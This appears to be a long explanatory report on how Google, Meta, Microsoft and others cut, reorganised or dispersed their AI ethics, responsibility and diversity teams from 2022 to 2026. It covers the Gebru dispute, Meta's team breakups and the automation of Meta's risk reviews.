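# Attacks on AI ethics teams and diversity programmes at technology firms, 2022–2023

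## What ethics teams and diversity programmes do inside a technology firm

In 2022 and 2023, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft, Google and Twitch (Amazon's live-streaming service) laid off, reassigned or removed employees whose job was to look for harm in the companies' own artificial intelligence systems. Several also shrank their programmes for recruiting and promoting a more diverse workforce. Former staff and outside researchers objected that the firms were discarding safeguards while rushing out more powerful products. The firms mostly replied that the work was continuing in another form. Meanwhile, some politicians, investors and commentators opposed both kinds of work as if they were the same, and called systems "woke AI" if they thought developers had given them a progressive political slant.

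Responsible AI is the industry's usual name for work inside a company to find and reduce harms from its AI systems, such as bias, opacity and misuse. The term is broad and loosely defined. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) had a definition ready for interviewees who had never heard the term, which included fairness, accountability, privacy, explainability and "societal impact". Here, an ethics team is any group whose main job is responsible AI, whatever the company calls it. Some companies have no such group. The 25 interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) included some with people who did this work within trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces a platform's rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content. A safety team, which is different from both, studies how to keep advanced AI systems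 under control or prevent catastrophic misuse.

### A working week on an ethics team

The closest thing to a job description is *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which is based on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. The interviewees measured harms, wrote guidance, reviewed products before release and spent a good deal of time persuading engineers to talk to them.

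The most technical part of the job is fairness testing, which means checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups, and finding out why. Suppose a company has a model that hides abusive comments. A tester takes a few thousand comments that people have marked as abusive or harmless, groups them by the writer's dialect, and runs the model on each group. The tester then calculates each group's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless comments that the model wrongly hid. If the model hides 40 of 1,000 harmless comments in one dialect and 90 of 1,000 in another, the rates are 4 and 9 per cent, so speakers of the second dialect have harmless comments hidden more than twice as often. An overall accuracy score can hide this difference, especially if the second group is small. The tester also calculates the false negative rate, which is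 the share of abusive comments that the model missed in each group. The groups can have similar rates on one measure and different rates on the other, so someone has to decide which kind of mistake does more harm in that product.

Companies rarely have data this clean. They often do not know their users' race or age, and some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed used language, region or postcode as rough stand-ins. One engineer had hundreds of possible subgroups, too many for a person to review each one's error rate. That team summarised the results with a few measures, including the variance (the average squared distance of each group's score from the mean, which is zero when every group gets the same performance) and a list of outliers. Several teams built their measures into the company's A/B testing platform, which shows two versions of a product to different users and compares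 the results. An engineer testing a new ranking formula would see its effect on fairness next to its effect on clicks.

Review before launch is more like paperwork, though it may be where an ethics team has most leverage. At the better-organised companies in the same study, product teams had to submit risk assessments, fairness measurements and comparisons with standard benchmarks. Named reviewers read these at several checkpoints, required some changes before release and listed slower ones for later versions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a mature version of this process. A product goes to a "sensitive uses" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft put more than 450 cases through that review between July 2025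 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a more general one. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how many launches the reviewers changed or stopped.

Ethics teams help engineers apply a company's principles to their work. A former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team recalled, in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, that colleagues would read the official principles and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them, and to write rules where there were none. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harms their system might cause and debated them during development. Other teams list types of harm, or rank the company's models by risk to decide where to start. Even this can be slow, as several people told Ahlawat and colleagues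 that documentation was incomplete, or that nobody understood a model from end to end because its original developers had left.

The rest is advice, and how it reaches engineers depends on where the adviser sits. A central team of specialists serves many product groups and does not report to them. Its members can compare products and raise awkward points with managers who do not appraise them, but they have to find product groups to work with. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees belonged to a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look for products to work on. Embedded staff sit inside a product group and report to its managers. They hear about plans early, but they answer to someone who wants to release the product. Many firms mix the two. Microsoft today has a central Office of Responsible AI and "champions" across its product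 groups.

The work of ethics teams and diversity programmes does not guarantee a better product. Organisational researchers use "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the results. Some critics go further and allege "ethics washing", meaning that a company uses ethics work to improve its image without changing what it does.

### What a diversity programme consists of

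A diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programme deals with a company's workforce rather than its products, and tries to widen the range of people the company hires, promotes and supports. Recruiters might visit historically Black universities, pay for internships, or ensure that the shortlist for a senior post includes candidates from under-represented groups. Managers and interviewers take training, typically on how bias affects hiring and appraisal. Employee resource groups, company-recognised networks of staff who share a background, such as Black employees, offer mentoring and a channel to management. They often have a small budget and an executive sponsor. Many large technology firms also publish yearly figures on the sex and ethnicity of their staff, and some set targets with deadlines.

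Most diversity work belongs to human resources, while ethics teams tend to sit in engineering, research or policy. They usually have different budgets and managers, so a cut to one is weak evidence about the other. Their subject matter does overlap in some areas. Fairness testing deals with race and sex, as diversity programmes do, and advocates of a more varied workforce have long argued that engineers notice failures that affect people like themselves. This overlap made it easy for opponents to group the two together.

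### Why both grew

Concern about public trust explains much of why technology firms formed ethics teams. Duffy, in the CNN article *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, recounts that after the 2016 American presidential election, platforms faced scrutiny over their effects on users, elections and society, and hired people to work on election safety, misinformation and extremism. Some also formed ethical AI teams. The pressure rose again in March 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, take 2018 as the year most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI.

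At first, one determined employee often did this work. In the older studies among the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers found bias by chance or tested for it only after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs, routine testing and standard documents. These changes could happen during a wave of cuts because a company can close its central team while writing ethics tasks into many other people's jobs. The findings call for some caution because most of the research consists of interviews with people whom researchers could find and who agreed to talk, which probably favours companies where the work survived. In addition, five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

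DEI programmes are older than AI ethics teams, and they expanded most sharply after 25 May 2020, when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Within weeks technology companies were promising money and setting numerical goals. Google, for example, said it would raise the representation of under-represented groups in its leadership by 30 per cent by 2025. Such commitments quickly created new posts and budgets when the companies were already hiring heavily.

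### Layoffs, and then ChatGPT

In 2022, interest rates rose and the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted heavily towards technology firms, lost about a third of its value. Start-ups began laying people off in March. Large firms followed from November, when, according to fDi Intelligence, the economic climate was hurting their share prices, customer demand and earnings. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce cut nearly half of the 147,000 technology jobs lost between October 2022 and January 2023.

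Estimates of technology job cuts in 2022 and 2023 vary by source. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *December 2023 Challenger Report* (2024), which covers cuts announced by US-based employers, lists 97,171 in technology for 2022 and 168,032 for 2023, the latter a few hundred short of the record set in the dot-com crash of 2001. The website Layoffs.fyi, which tracks job losses across the technology industry, has higher totals. Catacora's *Waves of Tech Industry Layoffs in 2023 Mark an Era of Productivity* (2023) reports the site's 2022 total as about 165,000, and TechTarget gives a later figure of 264,320 for 2023. Both sources show over 50% more cuts in 2023 than in 2022.

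OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its success set off a race to put similar systems into search engines, office software and social media. Platformer reported that when Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Jevin West, an information scientist at the University of Washington, suggested to Duffy that companies in such a race "probably don't want teams slowing them down". West was guessing at the motive from outside the companies, and the timing of some cases doesn't fit his explanation. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Elon Musk cut Twitter's ethics team in his first days in charge, weeks before ChatGPT's release.

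The best-known estimate of how many AI ethics jobs were cut comes from the Financial Times, which reported on 29 March 2023 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter had all cut responsible AI staff. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* says the newspaper put the number in the dozens, compared with tens of thousands of layoffs at big technology firms. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) notes that other outlets had already reported many of these cuts. A Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that the company was still investing in its responsible AI teams.

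The dozens of ethics jobs lost were a negligible share of all layoffs, but the teams were so small that a few dozen jobs could amount to several entire teams. Meta's team had around two dozen members, and Microsoft's ethics and society team had roughly 30 at its largest. A more useful measure would compare the share of ethics staff who left with the share of other staff who left. Nobody can calculate this without figures such as the number of ethics jobs among Google's 12,000 layoffs, which Google told the Financial Times it could not specify.

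### Four meanings of "attack"

People who speak of an attack on ethics teams may have any of four events in mind, and each needs different evidence.

A company may cut ethics staff to save money. Evidence of this would be that comparable teams lost a similar share of their people and that executives had no objection to the work itself. But cost-cutting is not neutral, since managers choose which teams to spare. Katie Harbath, a former director of public policy at Facebook, told Duffy that companies had built up their safety staff and still "all they keep getting is criticized", until chief executives began to wonder whether the investment was worth it. A chief executive who thinks that way is cutting staff both to save money and because they have stopped believing in the team.

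When a company disperses a team, the people keep their jobs but the group disappears. Meta told Bove that most of its Responsible Innovation staff were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Whether that is a loss depends on whether ethics is still the main part of their jobs, who manages them, and whether anybody still looks across all the products. Companies seldom publish these details.

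The most serious charge, and the hardest to prove, is that leaders cut a team because they were hostile to its work. The timing of a cut is not enough to prove this. Twitter let go about half of its 7,500 employees after Musk bought it, according to Fortune (2023), and a cut that deep would probably have hit an ethics team whatever the new owner thought of its work. Proof would have to come from what the leader said or wrote about the work, preferably before the cut, or from a clear sign that the team fared worse than those around it.

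Public denunciation does not necessarily lead to job losses. A senator or an investor can accuse a team of censorship, and its members may continue their work as before, though less happily. Linking the denunciation to a layoff requires evidence that it influenced the people who made the decision.

Events can also change character over time. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its ethics and society team to other parts of the company, and an executive assured the staff that the team was not going away. In March 2023 the company eliminated what was left. Each company's case therefore has to be judged by which of the four the evidence supports at each stage.

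## Google: researchers dismissed, then repeated reorganisations

Google's best-known dispute over AI ethics began in late 2020, two years before the big technology layoffs, so cost-cutting does not explain it. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI research team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job that December after a dispute with her managers about an unpublished paper. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February. Since then it has reorganised its responsible AI staff at least four times. Most recently, in September 2026, it moved about 90 people out of its main AI laboratory, with no reported job losses.

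Gebru was already well known when the dispute began. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* mentions her 2018 study, which found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35 per cent of the time and made almost no mistakes with white men. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers in the field.

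### What the paper argued

The paper was about large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text to predict strings of words. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with Gebru and several others, most of them at Google. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarised the draft. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) published the finished version in March as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title compares the models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

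This was an awkward subject for Google because its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, and the company used its own model BERT in its search engine. The models were also growing fast, from 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) in BERT in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in Switch-C, another Google model, by early 2021.

Bender and colleagues objected to this growth partly because of its carbon emissions and financial cost. They cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and collaborators that training one model with neural architecture search, which automatically tries out many designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. In machine translation, Strubell's group put the computing cost of a tiny gain in accuracy (0.1 points on a standard scale called BLEU) at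 $150,000. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to bear the effects of climate change for the sake of ever larger English models, when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

Their argument about training data was more fundamental. They wrote that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily representative. Some people have much less internet access than others, web crawlers collect only some online discussions, and developers then filter the results. Bender and colleagues thought each step favoured dominant views, making racist and misogynistic opinions more common in English training data than in the population. If a dataset is too large to document, nobody can check it for such problems. They recommended that developers set aside money for selecting and documenting text from the start,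 and build datasets only as large as they could document. Following this advice literally would probably have ruled out the largest models of the time.

The draft also warned that the race to build larger models drew researchers away from systems that might achieve real understanding or learn from smaller, better-chosen datasets. Because the models wrote so fluently, people could use them to deceive others or trust a wrong output. The draft gave the example of a Palestinian man who was arrested in 2017 because Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The claim that language models only manipulate the form of language has become much harder to defend as the models have improved, but Google did not give that claim as a reason for rejecting the paper.

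### Google's objections

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer published along with one from Gebru. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. By his account, somebody approved it anyway, and the authors submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He wrote that a group from several departments then decided it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, such as later work that had made large models much more efficient and recent work on reducing their biases.

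The point about energy has some merit, because the 284-tonne estimate was for an unusual procedure that required a great deal of computation, and Strubell's figure for training BERT once was more than 400 times lower. However, MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink models, reduce the computation they need and measure their biases, though the draft argued that these had not gone far enough. It had 128 references, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Authors often fix such gaps in revision, and the conference was going to peer-review the paper itself. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

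Gebru described a different process in her email. She said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing anything, had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing from public relations and policy for two months except requests for updates. A week before her holiday, a meeting appeared in her calendar with about two and a half hours' notice. According to her email, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November, and nobody would say who had objected. Her manager offered to read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She said she wrote a detailed response and received only another order to retract.

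The two accounts differ mainly on whether Google applied its usual rules, and Le Roux's comment is evidence that it did not. Both could be right about the timing, since a policy department can know about a project for two months and still receive the paper for formal review a day before the deadline.

Fortune (2021) reported that Google executives wanted Gebru either to retract the paper or to remove the Google authors from it. Removing their names would not have improved the literature review, but it would have separated the company from a critique of its own technology. An employer may reasonably refuse to put its name to work it considers poor, but it would then be protecting its reputation rather than applying the scholarly standard in Dean's email.

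The published paper omits most of the Google names. It lists four authors, including Gebru, under Black in AI, and Mitchell, as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators. With Gebru and Mitchell, they make five, the number of Google authors that Dean counted.

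### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru responded to the order with conditions for staying at Google. According to Dean, these included being told the exact feedback and the identity of everyone he and Megan Kacholia, the other executive behind the decision, had consulted. He said that if Google refused, she would leave and work on an end date. Dean's email concluded: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday. Instead, DatacenterDynamics reported, Google accepted a resignation with immediate effect and cut off her accounts.

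Both sides agree that Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving later. It is hard to call what followed a resignation, since she had proposed discussing the date and Google ended her employment before that discussion could happen. Alex Hanna, who worked for Gebru, said it was "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice-president that her boss had resigned when Gebru had not.

The dispute also concerned diversity. A few days before her exit, Gebru had written to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, telling colleagues to stop producing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She said that only about 14 per cent of her organisation's hires that year were women and that its leaders faced no consequences for this. Fortune (2020) reported her account that managers called the message "inconsistent with the duties of a manager" and dismissed her at once.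 Dean complained to staff about the same message and asked them to continue their diversity work. Gebru may therefore have lost her job over the paper, her criticism of the company's diversity programmes, or both. Her case was also one of the first in which a technology company's arguments about ethics research and about diversity became linked, though Gebru criticised the diversity programmes because she wanted them to achieve more.

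More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within days. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on research, because many leading AI ethics specialists worked for large technology companies, where the money was. Of all the events affecting Google's ethics staff, Gebru's exit comes closest to showing that leaders removed somebody because of her work, but it does not establish that they were hostile to the whole field. Dean said Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, and the company kept the Ethical AI team.

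### Mitchell's dismissal and a new manager

On 18 February 2021, Fortune reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee the ethics researchers. Google put them under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reported that she would run a new centre of expertise in responsible AI. Google was treating the reporting line as part of the problem, or at least as something it could change to calm its staff.

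Google dismissed Mitchell in the same week. It said that a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Many employers would dismiss someone for this, and the stated reasons did not concern the content of her research. But Mitchell had also co-written the disputed paper and publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these facts contributed to the decision. Her dismissal meant that the Ethical AI team had lost both of its leaders in under three months.

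### From layoffs to reshuffles, 2023–2024

Google's layoffs of January 2023 are harder to interpret than these two departures. Its parent company, Alphabet, cut 12,000 jobs, roughly 6 per cent of its workforce. Without a count of the ethics jobs lost, outsiders cannot tell whether Google cut its ethics staff at a higher rate. The company told the Financial Times that responsible AI remained a top priority.

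In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team, part of its Google Research division, with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory it had bought in 2014. Google said that the combined group, Google DeepMind, would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became the group's chief executive, while Dean left management to become Google's chief scientist, as Fortune (2023) reported. The merger created a problem for the responsible AI teams, which stayed in Google Research for another year while much of the work on the largest models went to the new group.

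Early in 2024 Google broke up a different group, Responsible Innovation, which reviewed internal projects against the company's AI Principles, its 2018 commitments about what it would and would not build. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role suddenly and that 90 per cent of the team moved to trust and safety, within the global affairs division. Some employees doubted that Google would still keep to its commitments. Google's April 2024 post *Building for our AI future* supports the general outline, though it does not name Responsible Innovation. It says the company had "recently moved other responsibility teams" into its central trust and safety team, where it was putting more money into testing AI.

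The people reviewing projects may have kept doing so after the move. But trust and safety departments mostly handle the abuse of existing products, whereas staff reviewing a project against the AI Principles could first ask whether Google should build the product at all. A manager mainly concerned with fraud or abusive content has less reason to set aside time for that question. It is unclear whether Google did fewer such reviews after the move, since the company has not published counts from before and after it.

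The same post announced that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built". This sensibly corrected the gap that the 2023 merger had opened. South China Morning Post's *Google consolidates teams with aim to create AI products faster* reports that Google wanted to release AI products more quickly and had recently faced broad criticism over historically inaccurate pictures from its image generator. Both gave the company a reason to put testers near developers, because finding a fault before launch is cheaper than withdrawing a product afterwards.

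### The 2026 move out of DeepMind

Two years later Google moved a responsibility team in the opposite direction. The move followed a change of leadership at DeepMind, which Google announced on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis stopped running the laboratory and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google said he wanted to concentrate on science. Dean and several colleagues left to start their own company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the changes in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, took over its daily management. He now reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026).

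About three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal obtained an internal email about DeepMind's AI responsibility team. Google planned to move the roughly 90-person team to global affairs, the division that runs its lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September and describes it as part of a wider reorganisation.

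The team does work that many people would call safety rather than ethics. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), a summary of Woo's report, the team tests whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. The weapons testers in particular need to know what a model can do before the public can use it.

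Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit their view of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. DIGITIMES reports that employees also worried about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

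That explanation is plausible, because Google already had trust and safety staff in global affairs and a fault in a model can appear in search, email and a chatbot at once. But it is nearly the reverse of the explanation from 2024, when Google moved its researchers to DeepMind so that they could be near the models and their developers. The two moves may not have involved the same people, and the models may have changed enough to justify a different arrangement. Still, Google has not explained publicly why being near other responsibility staff came to matter more than being near developers.

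There is also no good evidence that Kavukcuoglu or Pichai disliked the team's work. The timing suggests that the new leadership was deciding what belonged in DeepMind. Under pressure to catch up, the leaders might have wanted fewer people who could slow the laboratory down, or they might equally have wanted to shed anything that was not research or engineering. Either motive would have led to the same reorganisation.

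### What changes when nobody loses a job

The move to global affairs arguably frees the 90 people from one conflict of interest and gives them another, so whether they are less independent depends on whom they need to be independent of. Inside DeepMind, they belonged to the organisation that built the models, whose leaders wanted to release them. They now belong to one whose leaders want good relations with governments and the public. A policy executive has no launch deadline and may be glad to hear about a dangerous flaw before a regulator does. But if Google is lobbying against a law that the flaw would help to justify, the same executive has good reason to keep the finding private or soften it.

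The contrast was probably less sharp in practice. DeepMind had its own policy staff, and Stanford's undated biography *Tom Lue* describes Lue as a DeepMind vice-president in charge of legal, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance teams". So some of the laboratory's safety staff already had a boss who was also responsible for policy. They also worked in the same organisation as the engineers.

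The staff's concern about access therefore seems stronger than their concern about independence. Testers learn much of what they need to know informally. A colleague in the same group can tell them, without anyone's approval, that a new version of a model is unexpectedly good at chemistry or that its release has been brought forward by two weeks. Once the testers are in another division, they depend more on formal requests, which developers can answer slowly without ever refusing. Google could prevent much of the damage by guaranteeing the team early access to every model and a fixed period for testing, but no such guarantee appears in the accounts of the move.

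A reporting line also determines who appraises employees and who can overrule them. Gebru complained in her 2020 email that employees who argued for under-represented groups upset leaders, who then did not want to give them good ratings. A tester who delays a launch runs a similar risk if the manager doing the appraisal cares about that launch. Moving the team to global affairs may reduce that risk, but the team now has to send its warnings to another division to reach the people who can change the model. If the two divisions disagree, Pichai may have to decide, and few employees will want to take a doubtful test result to him.

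Publication could become the most visible difference. The 2020 quarrel was over a paper that Google's managers did not want to appear under the company's name, and it took place in a research division, where publishing was a normal part of the job. The 2026 team has moved to a division that exists to put Google's case to governments. If its researchers publish unwelcome results about weapons risks or the effects of chatbots as often as they did before the move, that would be better evidence of their independence than any assurance from Google.

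Google is still interested in the subject. In October 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that the laboratory was approaching nuclear experts for help in curbing dangerous misuse of AI. This is close to the work of the team that had left DeepMind weeks earlier. The recruits might support the transferred testers from inside the laboratory, which would ease the problem of access, or they might begin to replace them there.

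## Meta: an ethics team dispersed among product groups

Between June 2022 and November 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, broke up two central teams in three steps and scattered most of their members around the company. Google, by contrast, mostly moved its ethics staff from one division to another. Meta presented each step as a better way to organise the work, and there is no good evidence that executives objected to the work itself. Much less is known about what the former members did in their new jobs. The question became more important in 2025, when Meta began automating most of the reviews that its products had to pass before launch.

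### What the two teams did

Responsible Innovation had the broader job. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president and designer, set it up in 2018, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). It had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner, who looks at the whole patient early on and refers particular problems to specialists.

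A product team could come to office hours or book a "Foresight Workshop" while its design was still rough. Responsible Innovation staff helped it work out which of ten "dimensions" mattered for the project, such as autonomy, economic security, fairness or well-being. They then brought in the company's specialists on those subjects, and sometimes outsiders such as a philosopher, a filmmaker or people whom the product might affect. The discussions covered ordinary use, deliberate misuse and long-term effects. Early in the pandemic, for instance, the Responsible Innovation team asked designers of Covid-19 products to consider whether profiteers could exploit the products. Stewart said that the team advised and persuaded, and did not mention any power to stop a launch. Separate teams reviewed products for privacy and safety before release.

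In the best-known case, Responsible Innovation advised Facebook Dating against a filter that would have let users sort potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Dating team left the filter out, and ADN America reports that other dating apps soon did the same.

The example shows why a company might want generalists. A race filter would work as its designers intended, so a standard fairness test might reveal no error. A privacy reviewer would ask how Facebook obtained and stored the data. Neither review would necessarily address whether the company should help people exclude each other by race. The answer isn't obvious, since someone from a small minority might use the filter to find people with a similar background. However, the team itself promoted this case as an achievement, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Dating team would have made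 the same decision without its advice.

The other team, Responsible AI, dealt only with the company's AI systems. It began in 2020 with 30 people and grew to nearly 40, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarises Business Insider's reporting. The team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram, although some insiders thought this took too long.

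Hao (2021), in *He got Facebook hooked on AI*, was more critical, finding that the team had concentrated on bias and made little progress against misinformation and hate speech. In her view, Facebook favoured work on bias because it could help avoid regulation that might slow the company's growth, while leaders had repeatedly weakened or stopped projects against misinformation. This is partly a journalist's inference about motives, but it is a reason to doubt that a central team will be free to choose its own priorities.

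### Three reorganisations

In June 2022 Meta broke up the central AI organisation that included its Responsible AI team. Meta (2022) said that centralisation had given it "leverage in some areas" but had made AI hard to integrate deeply into products. Product groups would now own their AI systems. Jerome Pesenti, the vice-president who had run the organisation and planned the change, was leaving.

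This explanation does not fit Responsible AI well. The teams that worked on recommendations and advertising moved to product engineering, but Responsible AI moved to a group called Social Impact. On paper at least, this put the ethics staff further from many of the engineers whose systems they were supposed to examine.

Three months later Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation. In a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*, Meta spokesman Eric Porterfield said the company remained committed to the team's goals but could put its resources for safe and ethical design to better use in "more issue-specific teams". Most members would continue similar work elsewhere at Meta, though they had no guarantee of a new job. Zvika Krieger, who led the team, had left earlier that year, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible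 for discovering 'potential harms to society'*.

Meta was under financial pressure. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value since January, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it would have to "get more done with fewer resources", as Taylor recounts. But the salaries of two dozen people are trivial for a company putting $10 billion into the metaverse (its planned virtual world), and keeping most of them on would have made the saving even smaller. Cost-cutting may still have mattered indirectly, by forcing managers to decide which teams they could do without. Meta later told Bove that most of the staff were still there, so the change looks mainly like a dispersal, perhaps with a few job losses.

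Before Meta dispersed Responsible AI, it moved the team to Social Impact and then cut its staff. By October 2023 the team had an estimated 25 members. Its work had also shifted towards legal compliance. One insider told Business Insider that the new task was to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Benzinga reports that Pesenti called the shift reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

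On 18 November 2023 Meta confirmed that it was splitting up the rest of the team (Reuters, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, 2023). Most members would move to generative AI and others to AI infrastructure, and they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, according to Meta's statement, which PYMNTS's *Report: Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties* gives more fully. Unlike the move to Social Impact, this one brought ethics staff closer to the engineers. It also moved them to where Meta was putting its money, since Zuckerberg had told investors the month before that AI would be the company's biggest area of investment in 2024.

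### Beside the engineers or apart from them

There is a reasonable case for embedded staff. Someone who sits with the engineers hears about plans early, learns how a model works, and can turn a general principle into a particular design. A central team of 25 can't do that for every product at a company of Meta's size. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* (2023), industry analyst Kashyap Kompella saw "some logic" in the November move because ethics staff and engineers could learn about each other's goals and constraints.

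Responsible Innovation already existed to get involved early, so early involvement is a weaker argument for embedding ethicists in product teams. The group's main difficulty was that product teams had to seek it out. The teams least interested in ethics were presumably the least likely to book a workshop, whereas an ethicist embedded in one of those teams can take part without being asked.

However, Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, so an objection that causes a delay may count against an ethicist in one of those teams. The ethics work can also shrink without anyone deciding to end it. If a team is short of engineers, its ethicist may spend one week helping with something else, then another, until ethics is a small part of the job.

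A central team is also more likely to remember what went wrong in other products. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), a critique from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, mentions that Facebook once let advertisers target housing advertisements by race. Anyone who had worked on that problem would probably see its connection to a race filter in a dating app, but two ethicists embedded separately in advertising and dating might never discuss it.

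Porterfield's issue-specific teams would not necessarily have this weakness. A team working on privacy or child safety can serve the whole company and know far more about its subject than a generalist. But some problems involve several specialities. Fifteen months before Meta closed her team, Stewart wrote that privacy, safety and well-being often overlap and conflict. It is not clear from Porterfield's reported comments who would deal with those conflicts after the team closed.

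The timing of the final dispersal is also odd. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a commentary on the June 2022 reorganisation, observed that a central team can make it easier to share lessons and set standards when a technology is new. By that reasoning, Meta had more use for a central ethics team in late 2023 than a few years earlier, because many of its product groups had only just started working with generative AI.

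Meta could settle much of this from its own records. The most basic figure is the share of their time that former members of the two teams spent on ethics a year after they moved. Other useful measures are when they first saw each project, how many designs changed on their advice, and how often a problem found in one product later appeared in another. Records of serious disagreements between ethicists and product managers, including who prevailed and how the ethicist fared at the next appraisal, would help show how independent the ethicists were. Meta's decision would look right if embedded staff changed more designs and still won some arguments about launches. The case for a central team would be much stronger if they improved many details but never stopped or delayed anything important. These figures would need careful interpretation, because an ethicist who gives good advice early has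 less to object to later.

Kompella advises his clients to have ethics staff work alongside engineers and a separate group oversee risk and legal compliance. This seems the best solution, and Meta still had something like it in 2023. It had dispersed its ethicists, but human reviewers checked products before launch.

### Automating the reviews

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously done almost all of them, and product teams could not release an update to billions of users without their approval. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team must verify that it has met those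 requirements before it launches. Human reviewers still assess some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a review.

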